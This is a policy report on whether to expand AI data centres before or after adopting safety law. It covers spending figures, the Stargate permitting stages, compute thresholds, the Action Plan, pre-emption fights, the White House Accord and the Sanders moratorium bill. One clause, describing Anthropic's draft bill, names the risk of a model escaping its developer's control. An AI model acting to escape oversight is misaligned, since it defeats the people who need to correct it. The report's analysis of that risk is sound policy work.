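# Building AI compute and setting safety requirements: which comes first

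## What is being built, and what counts as a safety requirement

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training exposes a model to enormous amounts of data until it can do its tasks. Inference is using the trained model to answer users. Companies and governments are adding capacity for both at record speed, while safety rules for these systems are still new. A few American states have them, Congress is drafting legislation, and the White House relies mostly on voluntary agreements. People who accept that some rules will be needed disagree about when to introduce them. Some would build now and regulate once the harms are clearer, some want laws in place before more capacity is built, and others would attach safety conditions to each step of the expansion.

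### The scale of the build-out

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to their October guidance as totaled by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The same four companies spent $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024, according to Motley Fool figures cited by Quartz (2026). These totals include warehouses and offices, so the AI share is somewhat smaller. Microsoft cut its plan in October from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

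The largest single AI data centre is the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The next largest site, Colossus 2, is listed at 946 megawatts, a difference well within that margin of error. The growth trend is more certain than the ranking. Since mid-2024 the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263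 megawatts in 2028.

Governments are building too, on a smaller scale. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 185 government-backed AI projects up to June 2026. Infrastructure accounts for 59% of the projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Investment is far more concentrated than the project count, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. The index has no category for safety work, so the 59% figure doesn't show whether governments are neglecting it.

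Some public compute goes to safety. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the British technology ministry (DSIT), commits up to £2 billion by 2030, plans a twentyfold increase in the capacity of the country's AI Research Resource, and guarantees computing access for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. It does not require developers to hand over their models.

### One project, stage by stage

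Stargate is a $500 billion programme by the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank at seven American sites. The furthest along is in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The infrastructure firm Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the hardware inside them, and OpenAI uses it. This division of roles matters later because a legal duty must apply to a specific party.

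A developer chooses the site, and local government can usually refuse it through zoning. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres. Companies also change plans for their own reasons. OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but sent the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent plot. After zoning, the developer needs building, air quality and water permits from local and state agencies. Officials can then demand limits on emissions, noise and water use, and at least six of the seven Stargate sites will have closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water. A legislature could add a safety condition to the building permit, such as proof that the facility can protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The permitting office would then need expertise it has no other reason to have.

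The utility and the grid operator decide when a large customer may connect to the grid and on what terms. They can require the customer to pay for new lines or to cut its use when power is short. The queues to connect are so long that at least three Stargate sites will burn gas in their own plants, and Abilene uses both gas and the grid. If a government tried to control AI through grid connections, some builders could avoid that control by generating their own power.

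Chips are a narrower point of control. Oracle decides which chips to buy for Abilene, where Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building and eight buildings are planned. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let a company accumulate the newest chips only if it submits to oversight of its training runs. He thinks this is feasible because so few firms make the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

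Once the chips are in operation, Oracle and OpenAI control what happens on them. A regulator could require protection against intruders, regular usage reports and inspections. Belfield describes one technique, sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only that the chip is in use and can't see the computation.

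OpenAI decides whether to start a training run. Regulators usually measure a run by its total number of FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and apply extra scrutiny above a threshold, often 10<sup>26</sup>. Belfield would begin by having the developer notify the government in advance. Later, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run before it starts.

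A rough calculation shows how fast such a threshold ages. Epoch AI projects that the finished Abilene campus will equal one million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might keep 40% of that busy:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

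In practice, operators split a campus among many jobs, so this is a lower bound on the time. The people who set the threshold also meant it to rise. Still, one site could now reach in half a week a threshold that no training run had yet reached in 2024. A rule on training runs also leaves out inference, which could grow from 16% of British compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035, according to McKinsey estimates published by DSIT (2025).

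The developer also decides whether to release a model. A government could demand test results first, or forbid release until it has approved the model. The American federal government currently does neither. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks for a framework under which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before other partners get them, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

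In the United States, public officials can refuse land, air permits and grid connections. From the purchase of chips onwards, companies mostly decide for themselves, although export controls restrict where Nvidia may sell and some state laws now bind developers. Officials can therefore refuse mainly at the stages that have least to do with what a model can do.

### Safety requirements and site requirements

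In this report, a safety requirement is a binding duty meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Four kinds come up often.

- **Security** covers both the facility and the model, above all the weights. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection, and Belfield judged in September 2024 that no company met even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. That judgement is two years old.
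- **Testing** looks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would make it compulsory for the largest developers and add regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- **Incident reporting** obliges a developer to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong. California has required it of large developers since January 2026, along with publication of their safety frameworks, as the lawyer Tam, in *United States*, sets out.
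- **Approval before release** gives a government the power to hold a model back.

Three proposals under this last heading, none of them law, differ a good deal in strength. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, though MeriTalk notes that it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Stan (2026) reports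 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have their own draft, which includes a power to block unsafe models.

Site requirements cover a data centre's power, water, land and noise, and its effect on neighbours' electricity bills. They have little to do with safety requirements for AI models, as the Stargate campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows. Its developer, Vantage, promises closed-loop cooling and 70% of its power from solar, wind and batteries. Vantage could keep every promise, satisfy every permit and, if Congress passed Senator Mark Warner's bill, disclose the site's emissions and its energy and water use, all without anyone testing a model, securing its weights or reporting an incident. Those tasks fall to OpenAI as the future user, and measuring the site's water and noise would not show whether OpenAI does them. An AI developer could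 also test and guard its models scrupulously in a building that drains the local aquifer.

American politics often treats data centres and AI safety as a single issue. In an exit poll after the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres, and he also called for a pause on AI development. His voters may have wanted either or both. A ballot measure against a data centre is poor evidence that voters want models tested, even if it slows the supply of compute as surely as a safety law would.

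### The three orders

| Order | What happens to compute | When safety requirements bind |
|---|---|---|
| Build first, regulate later | It grows without a safety condition | After deferral: lawmakers postpone, suspend or withdraw them, or leave them voluntary, until harms are clearer |
| Safety law first | New construction waits, in the strictest version under a moratorium (a legal halt until a date or a stated condition) | Before the next large addition of capacity |
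| Conditions at each stage | It grows as long as developers meet the conditions | When a model or project reaches a stated capability or size, under an if-then commitment |

American federal policy is closest to the first row. State policy fits less neatly, because New York's duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois's annual audits in 2028, while construction continues. Existing capacity also matters to the case for the second row, since a halt on new data centres would leave those in New Carlisle and Abilene running.

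### How long each takes

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch's database. The first Colossus took 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

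The EU AI Act is the obvious law to compare. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force three years and three months later, in August 2024, with most of its duties due later still. One law is not enough to establish a typical time, and this one needed agreement among 27 countries. California's legislature took up its present act in early 2025 and had it in force by January 2026, although the governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. The construction figure also somewhat understates how long building takes. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing, which leaves out the search for a site, money and power, to the first sign of live operation, when much of a campus may still be unfinished.

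I would not say, then, that law is always slower than concrete.

Governments can also withdraw legal requirements before a data centre is finished. Construction at Abilene began while Executive Order 14110 was in force. President Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023, and it was the basis for the federal reporting duties for large training runs. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, while the campus was still under construction. Four months earlier, Belfield had treated those duties as the basis for later rules.

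### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, firms, investments and habits depend on the technology, and changing it means changing all of them. Collingridge argued that decision-makers should respond to this poor foresight by preferring choices that they can later recognize as mistakes and easily correct, rather than by giving up on control.

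The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave society unprepared. In Collingridge's dilemma, acting late is a problem because the technology has become hard to change. Waiting for evidence can go wrong even when the technology is still easy to change, because the harm may occur before the evidence is available.

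Those who would build first argue that harms are hard to foresee, and the ageing of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is a fair example. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, favouring mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But harms that are hard to foresee may also be hard to repair. Those who want law first argue that change will be harder later, and they can point to more than $700 billion of spending in a single year, on which the owners will want a return. But the need to act early does not settle what the law should say.

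Setting conditions at each stage is an attempt to address both difficulties by waiting for evidence about a particular model, but deciding before the next step that would be hard to undo. Some steps are harder to undo than others. A company can stop a training run within hours and withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published.

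## The case for building first and regulating later

People who would build first expect that society can correct most mistakes with AI after they happen. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set out the general view in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book mostly about the internet, drones and driverless cars. He argues that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default", and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention must first make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Thierer therefore allows exceptions, and much of his disagreement with people who want safety law first is over whether advanced AI is one. In 2024 he proposed that Congress stop the states from regulating AI during a "learning period". A year later House Republicans wrote a ten-year version into a budget bill.

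The Trump administration starts from the same presumption. It wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump said that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win a race with its adversaries.

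Views within industry are less uniform. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), accepts that AI needs more oversight. He wants one national standard without unnecessary barriers, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

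Four arguments support the position. They don't depend on one another, and some are much better than others.

### Knowledge of harms improves with use

1. Lawmakers can write a good rule only if they know which harms to expect.
2. People learn most about a technology's harms by using it.

Therefore lawmakers should let people use AI first and base the rules on what happens.

British history gives some support to regulating later. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. It concentrated on biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few firms (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). A British AI law passed that year would probably have covered those subjects and included little on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

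Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related case for releasing models gradually in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), recommending "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The Action Plan promotes a "try-first" culture, partly through regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. In March 2026 the British minister for AI said the state's testing body needed no further statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

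Learning from use works for harms that are common, visible and small enough to recover from. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users will complain and researchers can count the complaints. But the public may see no sign that a model's weights were stolen, and nobody can learn from a rare catastrophe until it happens.

Someone also has to collect the evidence. Where reporting is voluntary, companies may learn a great deal that lawmakers never hear. In September 2026, a group of advocates objected that the government had not published its framework for the voluntary model reviews that Trump ordered in June (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If use really is the best way to learn, lawmakers should require incident reports from the start and postpone only the rules that depend on those reports.

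### Early rules fix the wrong target

1. AI changes faster than legislatures amend their laws.
2. A law needs something that officials can measure, and what they can measure is usually a stand-in for the harm they fear.
3. As the technology changes, the stand-in and the harm come apart.

Therefore early rules burden harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

Legal thresholds for training compute are a good test of the case for building first. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's order of October 2023 set the threshold for its reporting requirement at 10<sup>26</sup>. In both cases, officials used compute as a proxy to find the few models that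 might be capable enough to help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon, preferably before the models were finished.

Training compute was a sensible stand-in. For a typical language model it comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The developer chooses both in advance and can report the total before the run starts. Experiments had also shown that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as C rises, and large runs cost so much that the thresholds spared nearly every university and start-up. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. They advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do.

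Better training methods have since weakened the link between compute and capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> model three years later with

10<sup>26</sup> × 2<sup>−36/8</sup> ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs,

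which is less than half the European threshold. The estimate is loose, since the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months the answer would be 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still far below the American threshold.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its model V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that in mathematics and coding it matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available.

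Compute used when a model runs causes a different problem for training thresholds. A model can often do better on a hard question if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and picks one. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles at two settings. The model scored 75.7% at the lower-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so both would fall on the same side of a training threshold. By running more inference, a user can get more capability out of a model after the regulator has classified it.

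As hardware gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs by the end of 2028, and many of those will be unremarkable by then. If the threshold were left unchanged, it would catch ordinary developers and miss some capable models, as supporters of building first predict.

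But waiting doesn't solve this problem, because a threshold that Congress chose in 2030 would become outdated too. Lawmakers can instead let a regulator revise the threshold, as the EU did. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. Lawmakers can also use a different measure, such as revenue. A House discussion draft of June 2026 applied to developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Changes in training methods don't make a revenue threshold outdated, but it would exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

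Britain tried to avoid the problem. Its 2022 policy paper favoured regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as Ritchie and colleagues record. But rules on use come too late if thieves copy a model, or it breaks out of a test, before its release. The threshold example is a better argument for rules that officials can adjust than for having no rules.

### Delay forgoes benefits

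1. AI will bring large gains in health, science and income.
2. Safety requirements and halts on construction postpone those gains.
3. People who die or go without in the meantime lose them for good.

Therefore a delay is justified only if it prevents at least as much harm as it causes.

Andreessen's remark about lives relies on the third premise. To put a figure on part of the cost, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). More than nine-tenths of the total therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which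 the two sides dispute. Wagener also measured the cost of differing state laws, much of which could also be removed by a strict federal law that replaced them.

The conclusion that lawmakers should weigh one harm against the other is hard to dispute, but it counts against some proposals much more than others. A moratorium of several years on new data centres could postpone a great deal. The review in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would last two months at most, and construction would continue during it. A duty to report incidents need not delay anything. A medicine that arrives two months late still helps most of the people who need it, but nobody can recover model weights once thieves have copied them. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still support much of what Congress is now considering.

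### Safety research needs compute

1. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in highly capable models, so researchers need such models to study it.
2. Training and running them takes a lot of compute.

Therefore a halt on new compute would slow safety research as well.

Both premises are plausible. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) used the first to explain why a company worried about advanced AI should build it. The British government accepts something like the second, since it guarantees its AI Security Institute access to computing power.

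But the same chips also make models more capable. If a developer uses 5% of its compute for safety research and then doubles its total, compute for safety research doubles, and so does compute for everything else. Safety improves only if researchers learn faster than new dangers appear, and neither premise gives a reason to expect that. The argument supports reserving some compute for safety researchers, but it gives no reason to postpone safety requirements, because a government can reserve compute and require developers to test their models at the same time.

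### The Action Plan and faster permits

The administration published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to CBS News, it contains more than 90 federal policy actions, including support for data centres, chip factories and the electricity grid. In the introduction, the administration writes that America needs to "Build, Baby, Build!", according to IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025). The plan is a set of instructions and recommendations to federal agencies. It imposes no duties on AI companies and cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the orders and agency decisions that carry it out.

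Trump signed one of those orders the same day. Executive Order 14318, which the Federal Register printed as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. Such a project, or one that supplies parts for it such as gas turbines or chips, qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

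- the sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The second condition repeats the definition, so any AI data centre large enough to count as a project qualifies. The other three conditions matter mainly for suppliers.

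A qualifying project may receive loans, grants or tax incentives. Agencies are to exempt more kinds of construction from detailed environmental review, and they presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger such a review. The order also opens federal land, including military bases, to developers. None of the four qualifying conditions concerns what a model can do or how well it is secured. In the same order, Trump revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had used to set conditions for AI sites on federal land.

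Executive Order 14318 still appears to be in force. An executive order lasts until a president revokes it or a court blocks it, and Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws does not change this one. But Order 14318 has limited reach, because a developer on private land still depends on local zoning and the utility.

### The attempts to stop state regulation

Federal restraint does little to delay regulation if the states regulate instead. Legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The administration and its allies in Congress have therefore sought pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

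Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. The 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on such laws for states that wanted federal money for AI infrastructure, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. PYMNTS reports in *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* that a second attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill also failed.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In the December 2025 order, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose part of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. They would lose what remains after paying for new networks, which is about $21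 billion across all states. House Democrats called the condition "blatantly unlawful" because Congress had already appropriated the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026).

The threat affected state legislation before anyone carried it out. Some Missouri legislators hesitated to support a bill on liability for AI harms because they feared it would cost the state $900 million. In Louisiana, representatives dropped or stopped work on four AI bills after the governor's office told them the White House was opposed. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports both cases.

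The agency that runs BEAD missed its March deadline for the conditions and then promised them for the summer. A September notice covered only a new round of network construction. Later guidance must still specify which states will lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Six senators were still pressing for that guidance on 30 September, as Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. The delay has also kept states without AI laws waiting.

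The other executive measures haven't settled the matter either. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that such laws are invalid where they conflict with federal rules. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

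In March, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but lets local authorities keep their say over where data centres go, the Los Angeles Times reports in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A state could no longer require a developer to test the models it trains in a data centre, though communities could still refuse the data centre over its water use. Congress has not enacted the framework.

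As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have set federal duties for developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs and barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

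Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). His reasoning is close to Collingridge's, since state laws, like data centres, become harder to remove as they accumulate.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team would check the controls, an independent auditor would assess them, and a board committee would oversee both. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed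 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft is one of the largest builders of data centres, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing.

The Accord is a clear example of deferring regulation. According to its text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), turning the promises into binding law "may make sense" as AI develops, but the Accord sets no date or condition for doing so. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes in *US AI accord*, so two companies could both report a clean audit after very different checks.

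Officials and the signatories met on 3 December to agree dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Missing a deadline carries no legal penalty. The Accord might still gain some legal weight indirectly, because voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What’s In A Name* (2026).

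## The case for safety law before new data centres

Six days before the companies signed the Accord, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected to relying on such promises. Voluntary commitments that reflect a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", he said, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, propose halting the most advanced AI development until a regulator has written binding rules. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would halt data centre construction.

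Much of the case for passing safety law first concerns how having the data centres already built affects lawmakers. A supporter of these bills therefore need not think that data centres are dangerous in themselves.

### Owners, lenders and workers

A strict safety rule is likely to face more opposition after a data centre is built, because it then lowers the value of something people own rather than disrupting a plan. At Abilene, Crusoe has the buildings, Oracle has the chips and OpenAI needs the computing. Projects of this size also tend to have lenders who expect repayment and local officials who count on the taxes. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups like this often get their way. A few firms with billions at stake will pay for lobbyists, while millions of people who each bear a small part of the risk mostly won't organise.

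Chips make their owners especially impatient because they lose value quickly. If a campus holds $30 billion of chips that last five years, each idle month wastes

$30 billion ÷ 60 = $500 million

before interest. An owner facing that bill would fight hard against a cap on training. It would have much less reason to fight a duty to report incidents, which leaves the chips running. Even a two-month review of a new model needn't idle the campus, since the developer could keep serving its older ones. The argument from entrenched interests is therefore a good reason to settle the most expensive rules early, and a weaker reason to stop construction for the sake of cheap ones.

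Construction also creates opponents, and it has made limits on data centres more popular, at least locally. By March 2026 more than 100 American communities had enacted moratoria on data centres, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and voters approved dozens more restrictions in November. That doesn't refute Olson, because neighbours organise against the noise and electricity bills they notice, and few can tell whether a developer has tested its model. Public resistance may grow with the build-out without reducing the industry's influence over safety rules.

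### Making inaction costly

At present, companies can keep building data centres if Congress does nothing. A moratorium would stop them until Congress passed a safety law, so firms that plan to spend more than $700 billion in a year would have a strong reason to lobby for one.

Sanders makes the point more modestly. His office says he wants to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Noor writes in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that, on the day Sanders announced the bill, he told reporters he feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes under way.

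Congress has tried this kind of pressure on itself before. In 2011 it scheduled automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, to force a budget deal, but the parties failed to agree and the cuts began in 2013. A moratorium on data centres would have a further problem, because some members might prefer the halt to any law that could end it. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep construction frozen.

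### Harm that nobody can undo

Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, Roll Call reports. He also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton's figure is a personal judgement that nobody has a method for checking, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. A company can still build after waiting a year, whereas extinction is permanent, so even a much smaller risk could justify a long delay if the delay reduced that risk.

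The irreversible steps are mostly the training, theft or release of a dangerous model, whereas an owner can switch a data centre off. Irreversibility therefore seems a better argument for stopping certain training runs than for stopping construction. The best reply is that limits on construction are easier to enforce. Satellites can photograph a building site, but an inspector outside a running data centre can't easily tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work. A government that doubts it can police training may prefer to limit the machines.

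### From the pause letter to Congress

The best-known early demand was for a pause in training. In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

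Hinton, Bengio and others went further in a 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. They called for a prohibition on developing it, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support. The 2023 signatories had asked for a fixed minimum period, whereas the 2025 statement would keep the prohibition in place until both conditions are met.

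Sanders quotes both documents in the findings at the front of his moratorium bill, though neither called for a halt on data centres. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. Both men said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if other countries did the same. A halt in the United States alone would not meet that condition, so their remarks support the bill less than the findings suggest. Many of the other quotations are predictions of job losses.

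Some employees at AI companies support a unilateral halt to advanced development. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### The data-centre moratorium, clause by clause

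Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the official print of the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442 in the House on 24 June, with nine cosponsors according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

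The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* counts a facility as an AI data centre if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The second is that it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling for its hardware or has racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the definition by dividing a campus into small buildings.

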